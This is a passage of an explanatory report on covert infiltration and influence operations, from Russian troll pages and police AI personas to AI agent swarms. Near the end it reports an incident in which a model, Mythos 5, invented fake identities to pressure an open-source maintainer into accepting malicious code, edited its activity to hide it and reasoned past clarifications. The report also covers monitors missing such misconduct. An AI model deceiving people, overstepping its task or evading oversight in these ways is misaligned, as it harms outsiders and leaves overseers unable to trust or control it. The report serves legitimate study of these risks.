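The agency ran Heart of Texas, a Facebook page with about 250,000 followers that promoted Texan independence and hostility to immigrants. It used the page to call a rally against the "Islamization" of Texas outside an Islamic centre in Houston on 21 May 2016. It used another of its pages, United Muslims of America, to call a rally to "save Islamic knowledge" at the same place and time. Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate committee, said the agency had spent about $200 promoting the two events.

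People came to both rallies and shouted at each other across the street. Nobody from Heart of Texas was there to meet its supporters. The agency's advertisements had given each side a date, an address and an opponent. Like the FBI's forged letters, they exploited existing hostility rather than giving either side a new belief.

Only about a dozen people turned out for the anti-Muslim rally, a tiny fraction of the page's followers. The counter-protest was larger, but some of those people would presumably have opposed the rally whoever called it, so the second page may have added little. Houston is good evidence that a foreign office can start a small confrontation for little money. It also shows that a page's followers will not necessarily act on what they read there.

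### Blacktivist

The Senate committee found that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. Its Facebook page Blacktivist posted about police violence and Black pride, and at its height had more likes than the verified Black Lives Matter page. By the committee's count, users reacted to, commented on or shared the page's posts 11.2 million times.

Most of this content resembled genuine activists' posts, which is why people followed it. On 3 November 2016, five days before the presidential election, the agency paid to promote a post on Blacktivist's Instagram account. The post told readers to "choose peace" and vote for Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, and assured them that they would not be wasting their vote. The agency was trying to change its followers' goals by turning their anger about policing into votes that might otherwise have gone to Clinton.

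Malinovsky had also earned trust through useful work before he misused it, but his colleagues noticed when he skipped a passage of their statement. Blacktivist's followers had no agreed statement to compare with the post about Stein and no meeting at which to object. Nobody knows how many of them took the advice, and some may have preferred Stein already.

### The raids on Black Lives Matter channels

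Blacktivist's operators wanted people to keep reading, but in June 2020 users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, tried to stop Black Lives Matter activists from talking to one another. *Infiltration operations* (Davey, 2020) describes how researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue watched these raids almost in real time.

The activists were organising protests in public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. Users of 4chan's "politically incorrect" board posted links to the channels and discussed how to disrupt them. Some spammed the channels with racist and antisemitic images. Others posed as left-wing activists and started trivial or absurd conversations to distract people, or set up fake Black Lives Matter channels that mocked the movement. The board's users also advised each other on how to collect members' details for later harassment and how to make false reports to the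 police.

The raiders wanted to break large channels into small ones to make central organising harder. They also let members know that the far right was watching, to make them reluctant to share information. According to Davey, activists began to second-guess one another and moderators eventually closed several channels.

The spam proved that hostile strangers had got in, and with impostors among them, anyone who said something odd might be a raider. Organisers in Chicago had faced a similar problem in 1968, when they threw away genuine offers of beds because the FBI had mixed in false ones. The raiders didn't need convincing life stories, because they only had to be plausible for a few messages.

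Davey doesn't estimate how many protests the raids delayed or prevented. Closing a channel may have been a sensible response, if the organisers could move to a safer one. But the raiders would still have forced the move, and newcomers who had only the old link might not have found the new channel. The raids depended on a crowd of volunteers who happened to be interested that week, whereas software could supply a crowd at any time.

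### What makes a set of agents a swarm

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

1. They keep persistent identities and memories.
2. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply.
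4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

A persona with a lasting identity and memory can become an acquaintance. Varied content makes the personas look independent. Older bots often posted the same text in bursts, and platforms generally detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence. Agents can each word a message differently, post at different hours, and stage arguments in which one persona objects and then lets another persuade it.

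The agents can adapt by trying many versions of a message, tracking which ones people answer or the platform promotes, and passing the successful ones to the other personas. An agent that works across platforms can follow someone from a public argument on X into a Telegram channel. Human oversight may be limited to an operator setting the aim.

People have done most of this before. The Internet Research Agency's staff kept up identities for years on several platforms and tracked how audiences responded. CREST describes leaked files from another Russian company, the Social Design Agency, whose staff recorded posting 14,606 comments, nearly a hundred a day, on 21 British news sites in five months of 2022. The files suggest that they prepared sequences of comments that would look like an argument between readers. An AI swarm would remove most of the labour and could respond much faster.

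Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People partly judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a hundred personas run by one operator can look like a hundred people with independent opinions. The paper also mentions that genuine users may be accused of being bots, which would be a new form of snitch-jacketing.

### The agent-run campaigns of 2026

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents in influence campaigns. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) drew on interviews with American officials and security researchers who knew about the campaigns. The operators downloaded Chinese open models, which anyone can modify and run, and in most cases turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds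 of agents then opened networks of accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. Officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating messages.

The Iranian state's campaign targeted Americans. Its personas claimed to be ordinary residents of big cities, attacked the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts in the first half of 2026, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), an abridged version of the Times article. The officials and researchers also traced the Chinese campaign to the state, but the article gives few details about it.

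Two other campaigns came from Israeli companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against him. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that this was defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), he said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had not been very successful.

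Posting on both sides does not show what IntelEye was trying to do. The Internet Research Agency did it to set people against each other, but a company testing agents might also want them to argue for different positions. The purpose made little difference to the people who answered the comments, because they were debating an election with software they took for fellow voters.

People with knowledge of the campaigns called them crude. The reporting shows that the agents coordinated and used several platforms with little human involvement, but not whether they remembered the people they spoke to or changed their approach in response. So the campaigns had some of the five properties but may have lacked others. This probably explains why Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms working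 at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people providing local knowledge, credibility and judgement, and models providing volume, translation and support for the personas.

### What staff still did themselves

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that fit that expectation, one by a Russian group and one by an Iranian group. Both groups had used ChatGPT. The Russian operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

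The Russians worked through a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, which they seem to have controlled under the invented name "Mia Clark". They recruited people in Latin America who did research in good faith, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that these recruits, rather than ChatGPT, appear to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI found signs of a link to a Russian organisation that others have described as a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations.

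The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI observed that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some steps easier.

OpenAI could see only what the operators did with its own models. The operators might have used another company's model, or an open one on their own computers, for work that ChatGPT would refuse. Even so, human employees, unlike the software, can meet people in Lima or Buenos Aires and have pasts that others can check. The FBI also benefited from sincere helpers when it founded a Klan group, some of whose members did not know who was behind it.

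### Did the campaigns change opinions?

Language models have shifted people's firmly held beliefs in the laboratory, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms could manipulate beliefs across whole populations. They present the harms as conditional and acknowledge the best-known evidence against large effects, a 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues of the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter. Eady's team surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and compared changes in their answers with the posts they could have seen from accounts they followed. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

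The most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans, so pro-Trump messages had little room to persuade them. The study is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung large numbers of voters. It doesn't cover Facebook or Instagram, where Blacktivist had its following, and it could not have detected an effect on the few people who went to Houston. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so failing to move votes would not mean it failed entirely.

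In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Among her examples, Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet in Moldova used it to churn out articles. Both uses save propagandists time, but that isn't evidence that readers are persuaded.

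Reported engagement is mostly low. An earlier operation's posts about American candidates had received little or no response when OpenAI (2024) exposed it. The Iranian operators of 2026 also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. Their articles did better, and one outlet that carried them had almost two million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the operations OpenAI investigated, false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did. Once an editor accepts an article, it benefits from the outlet's reputation, and a new account has no such reputation.

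Operators' claims deserve as much suspicion as the FBI field offices' reports of success. The Russians who used ChatGPT to write to their superiors took credit for events they had nothing to do with. One of their better supported claims was about a fake email, supposedly from an education authority in Lima, that told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

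Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University think researchers should also measure what people talk about. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they describe following 11 false stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign had spread through paid influencers. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used "Cartier" and "Zelenskyy" in the same post before, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts that contained both. On average, a story made up about 8 per cent of everything said about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

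This is a large effect on a conversation, and a survey of opinions might not detect it at all. But a count of posts that mention Cartier includes posts mocking or correcting the story. The campaign also relied on influencers who already had audiences, so we can't infer from its success what newly created AI personas would achieve.

A campaign's effects are even harder to isolate when it joins a genuine dispute. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans were already making that complaint, so an increase in complaints after the comments appeared would not show who had caused it.

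### Speaking to a public and belonging to a group

Nearly all this evidence is about broadcasting, in which the operator sends messages to many strangers and hopes that a small share will respond. The Iranian personas that tagged journalists were broadcasting, even though each had a name and a home city. An infiltrator who belongs to a group reaches fewer people, but they know the infiltrator, answer messages and may give the infiltrator a job or share a secret.

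A failure to shift public opinion is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent would fail inside a group. In San Diego, an FBI informant turned a circle of activists against a draft counsellor with one remark at a meeting, an effect no national survey would have detected. The covert experiment on Reddit, in which researchers tested AI-written comments on people in a debating forum, was closer to infiltrating a group than the state campaigns were, though debating a stranger is still very different from working with someone for months.

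The reporting on the 2026 state campaigns does not describe any agent that joined an activist group's private discussions and stayed. Perhaps none did, or perhaps nobody has found one. A government that wants to influence an election also has little reason to spend six months in a forty-member tenants' association. A company the association is campaigning against might have a reason, and so might a police force.

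An operator of this kind would care more about what a persona remembers than about how many personas it runs. One persona that remembers who quarrelled with whom could be enough, and it would avoid the similarities between accounts that platforms usually use to recognise a coordinated campaign.

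## AI personas sold to American police

Police departments near the Mexican border have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for AI personas, the technology news site 404 Media reported in April 2025 in an investigation with WIRED. Massive Blue, a New York company, sells the personas under the name Overwatch. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* draws on contracts, messages and presentations obtained through dozens of public records requests. Massive Blue designed the personas to collect intelligence on suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists, which makes Overwatch the closest documented link between AI and the undercover policing of protest.

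### How Overwatch is meant to work

According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the software scans open social media and other online channels for potential suspects, then uses a persona to talk to them by text message or on social media. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) reports that each persona has its own accounts and an AI-generated profile picture, and that the marketing material describes the personas as "immediately deployable across all digital channels". A persona is supposed to win a suspect's trust and draw out information that could serve as evidence.

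British undercover officers usually chose a group and then spent months getting into it. Software that starts by scanning posts could pick out individuals instead. Someone who wrote angrily about a war might be contacted by an AI persona posing as a sympathetic stranger, even if they had never joined a group.

Massive Blue's sample personas include "Heidi", a 36-year-old divorced woman from San Francisco with no children. *AI Big Brother Is Watching and Conversing With You* describes her as outspoken, lonely and "body positive", with baking and "activism" as her hobbies. Another persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. She speaks the right dialect of Arabic, uses the encrypted messaging app Signal, and is labelled a "honeypot", meaning a lure. "Jason" is a shy 14-year-old boy whose family comes from Ecuador. The company also listed escorts, a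 pimp, a "college protestor" and an "external recruiter for protests".

Heidi's loneliness would give her a reason to keep writing to strangers. It could also explain why nobody in a group had met her friends, much as British officers' stories of dead or estranged parents explained why nobody had met their families. The recruiter persona is more troubling than the protester persona, because recruiting people to a protest means steering them. But these personas were samples in a sales presentation, and a few lines of biography don't show that the software could keep up a friendship for a month.

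### The Pinal County contract

Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for Overwatch and paid for it with a state grant meant to prevent human trafficking. The package included round-the-clock monitoring of websites and social media and "up to 50 AI personas across 3 investigative categories", according to WIRED's description, quoted in Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online*.

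404 Media knew of no arrests resulting from Overwatch by the summer of 2024. The county sheriff's office said it had made none after six months, though it was following a lead in an arson case. Criminal Legal News puts the cost at nearly half a million dollars, but that may be the size of the whole grant, because Arizona's anti-trafficking fund offered up to $500,000 per agency, according to the Arizona Department of Public Safety's *FY2024 Human Trafficking Program* (2024).

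Massive Blue would not say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had contributed to. Mike McGraw, a co-founder, told 404 Media that the company was proud of helping prosecute traffickers and that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected county supervisor, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme, the deputy called the details "essentially trade secrets" and said he didn't want to "tip our hand to the bad guys".

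The police have a fair reason to keep a persona's name and photograph secret, since a trafficker who recognised them would stop talking. That reason doesn't explain why the company can't say how many arrests there have been, or why an official who votes on county spending couldn't have had a private briefing.

Emanuel Maiberg, one of the 404 Media reporters, thinks human trafficking attracts unproven technology because few people know where it happens or who commits it. He told Malwarebytes' podcast that nobody would believe a chatbot could reduce gun crime, but people might entertain "a high tech science fiction solution" to trafficking.

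The lack of arrests counts against Overwatch as a tool for catching traffickers, although six months is a short time for such an investigation. It is much weaker evidence of what personas could do among protesters, because London's Special Demonstration Squad mostly produced reports on people who had committed no crime, and its managers considered it a success.

### Has a persona contacted a protest group?

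The published reporting doesn't show an Overwatch persona in contact with any protest group. *AI Big Brother Is Watching and Conversing With You* says police are already using the product on protesters, but it cites 404 Media, which wrote only that the personas were "designed to" interact with protesters. Pinal County's money came from a grant for reducing trafficking, which is also some evidence against such use there, though the arson lead suggests that the sheriff's office did not keep strictly to that purpose.

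Jason Koebler, another 404 Media reporter, asked the county for all its records on the company, including usage policies, privacy assessments and any case reports in which officers had used Overwatch. The correspondence in his *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released two sets of files in 2024 and described them as mostly emails. Koebler appealed because presentations and attachments were missing. The county asked him which ones he meant, received no reply and closed the request. The incomplete release doesn't show whether the county had any case reports or policies, and personas could have had conversations that never reached a case report.

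Other agencies also dealt with the company or at least discussed it. Koebler obtained records from the Texas state police, to whom Massive Blue had given a presentation, in *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024). He also obtained 83 pages from a sheriff on the Arizona border in *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*. Neither set of records shows that the agency bought anything. The sheriff of Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, found no records, according to *Massive Blue (Maricopa County Sheriff)* (2024).

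Little about Overwatch seems to have become public since 2025. In August 2026, WBUR's radio segment *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) revisited the subject with Koebler as its guest. There is no well-documented renewal of the Pinal contract, and no known court case tests evidence from one of the personas.

### Stings that did lead to arrests

Police have made arrests with simpler uses of AI. In October 2026, an investigator in Livonia, Michigan, described setting up a dating profile for "Caleb" with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy. A person wrote Caleb's messages, including one telling a man who had contacted him that he was 15. The man allegedly exchanged sexual messages with Caleb for days and planned to visit. Officers used facial recognition to help identify the man, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview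 AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). In Connecticut, Hartford police made three arrests after using AI to make a detective look younger in photographs, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations*.

Police used chatbots in part of a five-week operation against people trying to buy sex. Officers in six cities placed fake advertisements that led to the bots, which exchanged messages with thousands of people, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *500 sex buyers arrested in national sting, including 45 in Cook County*. The operation led to 503 arrests across 11 states, but officers also ran street stings and placed other decoy advertisements, so it's unclear how many arrests were due to the bots.

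In Livonia and in the chatbot operation, the targets made the first approach and wanted something specific. The conversation only had to last until they agreed to a price or a meeting. A persona in a protest group would have to be interesting or useful to people who wanted nothing from it, possibly for months, which none of these stings tested.

### Compared with an undercover officer

If Pinal County had used all fifty personas, each would have cost $7,200. The FBI paid "Anna", its informant in the McDavid case, about $65,000. Both figures leave out the cost of having detectives check information from a persona or an informant. On the results known in 2024, Overwatch was expensive for each arrest, even though the price of each identity looks cheap.

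The larger difference is scale. An officer can write to several suspects in an evening but, unlike an AI persona, has to sleep. The Special Demonstration Squad began with no more than sixteen people in the field for all of London, while a single Arizona county bought up to fifty AI personas in one contract.

Police managers supervised the London officers, but Pinal County's package covered the "development, deployment, monitoring, and reporting" of the personas, which suggests that Massive Blue's staff would do much of a handler's work. The published accounts don't establish whether an officer had to approve a message before the software sent it. Reading every message from fifty busy personas would take up officers' whole day, but without that review a persona might encourage a crime before anyone notices. Criminal Legal News raises the possibility that a persona could tell a distressed suspect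 or victim to commit suicide, as other chatbots have done.

Software can keep a complete record of its conversations, but Criminal Legal News asks whether Overwatch's logs are digitally signed, which would reveal any later changes, and whether detectives could leave out conversations that didn't suit them. A useful log would also need to include the instructions given to the model.

### American rules on undercover accounts

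American law gives people little protection when undercover police deceive them. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not protect someone who unknowingly confides in an informant, because anyone who confides in another person takes that risk. A defendant could argue that nobody knowingly takes the same risk with software, but judges may reply that the secret reaches the police either way.

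The First Amendment protects protest, but activists may struggle to get a case into court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that courts could not hear a challenge to the US Army's monitoring of political activity because the plaintiffs complained only that the existence of the monitoring discouraged people from speaking. Activists who objected to a persona like Heidi would have to show a more specific injury, and would first have to discover that she was a police persona.

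Local rules can be stricter. In Memphis, a police detective used a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to befriend activists, some of them in Black Lives Matter. In 2018 a federal judge found that the city had broken a 1978 court-approved agreement that barred it from gathering political intelligence. The agreement would presumably also cover an AI persona used for the same purpose, but few cities have such an agreement.

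Policies vary by police department. A 2012 New York police order required officers to get approval for an online alias. A department could apply a similar rule to an AI persona such as "Heidi" by approving it before it goes online. The rule would be harder to apply to a message that no officer wrote or a suspect that the software chose.

Facebook's rules ban fake accounts and make no exception for the police. In 2018 the company told the Memphis police department to stop using them and shut down Bob Smith's account. A platform that finds an AI persona's account can close it too. But breaking a platform's rules is not in itself a crime, and evidence that police obtain through a banned account isn't automatically inadmissible.

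### What a defendant would learn

Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors have had to give defendants evidence that is favourable to them and material to the case. Federal rules also generally entitle defendants to their own recorded statements. Someone charged because of a conversation with Heidi should therefore see at least their own messages. It's less clear whether they would see the model's instructions or Heidi's messages to other suspects. An entrapment defence should be available because the police hired Massive Blue, and these records could support it. But prosecutors might call them irrelevant, and Massive Blue might call them trade secrets.

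Defendants may never hear about a persona that only supplied a lead. Criminal Legal News warns that police may describe personas as confidential informants, as a Florida department did with a cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones. Courts let prosecutors protect an informant's identity partly because the informant could suffer reprisals, but that reason doesn't apply to software. The Livonia investigator told the court that Caleb's picture was AI-generated, so police can evidently disclose such details and still bring a case.

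California's SB 524, passed in October 2025 and listed in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker 2025 Enacted Legislation*, requires police officers to disclose when they have used AI to write an official report. A department could comply fully without disclosing whether a person or an AI had talked to the suspect.

All these duties depend on a prosecution, and gathering intelligence on a protest group seldom leads to one.

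### British authorisation of covert sources

British police need authorisation before they use a "covert human intelligence source". The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 defines this as a person who establishes or maintains a relationship with someone in order to obtain information covertly. A senior officer must consider the deployment necessary and proportionate. Other officers must take day-to-day responsibility for the source, oversee its use, and keep records. An undercover officer's deployment can continue beyond twelve months only if an independent judicial commissioner approves it.

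An AI persona can't be the source because it is not a person. The officer who runs it might be, since arguably the officer is establishing the relationship and the software is only a tool. The government's code of practice partly supports this reading, because under the code, officials who interact with people online without revealing who they are should consider whether they need authorisation.

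The argument works well when one officer directs one persona at one suspect. It is weaker if the software selects its own targets and befriends hundreds of them overnight, because a senior officer can hardly judge whether it is proportionate to deceive people nobody has yet identified. The Act does not specify what should happen in that case, and its requirement to look after the source's welfare makes little sense for software.

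Police might instead seek authorisation for "directed surveillance", a separate power under the same Act to watch people covertly for a particular investigation. Its safeguards are lighter, and Parliament wrote them for watching people rather than befriending them.

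## Invented contributors who pressured software volunteers

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to pressure a stranger who maintained an open-source software project. Police who deploy an AI persona have decided to deceive someone, but nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. Open-source projects publish their code so that anyone can suggest a change, and a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. Contributors may work together for years without meeting, so a maintainer judges them mostly by their work and by what other people write on the project's pages. A few years earlier, somebody had used both kinds of evidence to take over much of a project called XZ Utils.

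### Jia Tan and the XZ maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of data compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it largely alone for over a decade. In October 2021 a contributor called "Jia Tan" sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More followed, and Collin began accepting them in early 2022.

That April, an account named "Jigar Kumar" complained on the list that one of Jia Tan's changes was still waiting. In May, "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for the delays and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar complained more harshly, writing that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin answered that he hadn't, but that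 long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over the main project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. Kumar and Ens soon stopped writing.

Most people who have studied the affair think Kumar and Ens were sock puppets of whoever ran Jia Tan, because they had almost no other presence online and disappeared once Collin gave way. Nobody has proved it. The delays they complained about were real, so Collin could not easily dismiss them as troublemakers. Jia Tan never had to ask for control, because other people demanded that Collin give it to someone and Jia Tan was the only helper available.

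Collin might have shared control anyway, since he had raised the possibility before the harshest messages arrived. He was tired and had good reason to welcome a competent assistant. Jia Tan gained influence by being useful, as Malinovsky had among the Bolsheviks, and the complaints probably only sped up the process.

By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of XZ. The February 2024 version contained hidden code that could have given its author access to a huge number of computers. Accounts with little history then urged Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, to adopt it.

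### The slow login

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database on a test machine when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March. Linux distributors quickly withdrew the new versions, which had mostly reached only test and pre-release systems.

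Freund discovered the infiltration by accident, and might have noticed nothing if the hidden code had run faster. In over two years, nobody had publicly exposed Jia Tan, Kumar or Ens from their behavior, and nobody has publicly established who was behind them. A protest group could hardly count on a similar accident, because an infiltrator's bad advice causes no measurable delay.

### What Mythos 5 had been asked to do

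The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must find a protected piece of data called a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. AISI gave the models access to the open internet and switched off their developers' filters against hacking to measure the most they could do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

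Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduce the general instructions, which described the model as an expert in a hacking competition, listed its tools, and told it to find and submit the flag. The instructions included the advice "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". They did not mention contacting, persuading or deceiving anyone, and AISI confirms that it never instructed the model to deceive.

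AISI's instructions didn't forbid manipulating people either, because a ban had not seemed necessary with models that developers had trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. That may have pushed the model towards other routes, but Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

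### Several identities, one code change

After its authorised attempts failed, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, and settled on one that belonged to people with no connection to the test. It researched the maintainers, submitted a malicious change that it presented as helpful, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

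The maintainer refused the change. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when a security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions were part of the same sustained effort.

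UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still reported none in October. But Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

Mythos 5 had turned to sock puppets, probably the same method that worked on Collin. But the episode lasted no more than four days, and Mythos 5 had no record of useful work on the project. The maintainer had little to lose by rejecting a stranger's code, whereas Collin would have been turning away his only regular helper. An agent left running for two years could build a record of useful work before it used sock puppets.

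One of the agents also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used those accounts. Such coordination is a defining feature of an AI swarm, although nobody had planned it in this case.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 may not have known it was targeting real people. During the incident it referred to them as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI tested how much this belief mattered by replaying the episode with a simulated internet.

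A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software periodically has it summarise its progress and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack, or at least its preparations, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Adding a direct prohibition worked far better than adding facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion.

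Anthropic's own replays had similar results. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays that began midway through the attack or later, and in 5 per cent when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

Separately from the attack runs, AISI also asked Mythos 5 whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered yes to both. It did not admit the harm and then attack in the same conversation, but its answers were still a poor guide to what it would do. A group that asked a suspected AI participant whether it would ever deceive them might likewise get a sincere-sounding "no" that did little to predict its behavior.

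When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. One was that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many programmers do. Another was that the project resembled the exercise, although the model had found the project by searching for that resemblance. A third was that responsible organisers would never direct it at a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that every clearly invalid reason favoured continuing, and think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". According to Tech Times UK, AISI cautioned that the reasoning may not have caused the attack, but only justified a plan the model was already following.

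### How newer models behaved

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Two Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did so much less often, Opus 5 in 1 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. A third, Opus 5.5, never did, and neither did OpenAI's older GPT-5.5.

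The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Better training may have made its successors less willing to attack, or they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. AISI could not separate these explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which was true in this simulation.

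The models also stopped short of an attack for different reasons. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it was mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to open a GitHub account. A platform that makes accounts hard to create may therefore stop an agent that would otherwise go ahead.

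### Manipulation without a handler

Azef, Anna and the London officers all had handlers, and people could expose them by finding that connection. If the GitHub maintainer had traced the fake users to AISI, there would have been no order to find, because AISI's staff did not know what the model was doing and shut it down when they found out. Asking who had a grudge against the project would not have helped either, because the agent targeted it only as a possible route to the flag.

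AISI was still responsible for the conditions. It set the goal, left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. Marx's explanation of how informants become provocateurs without orders fits this case quite well, because the agent had a difficult task, loose instructions and nobody checking its methods. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

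AISI had a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, but a record helps only if someone reads it sceptically. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An operator skimming the log might also have accepted the model's reasoning.

### One test with the safeguards off

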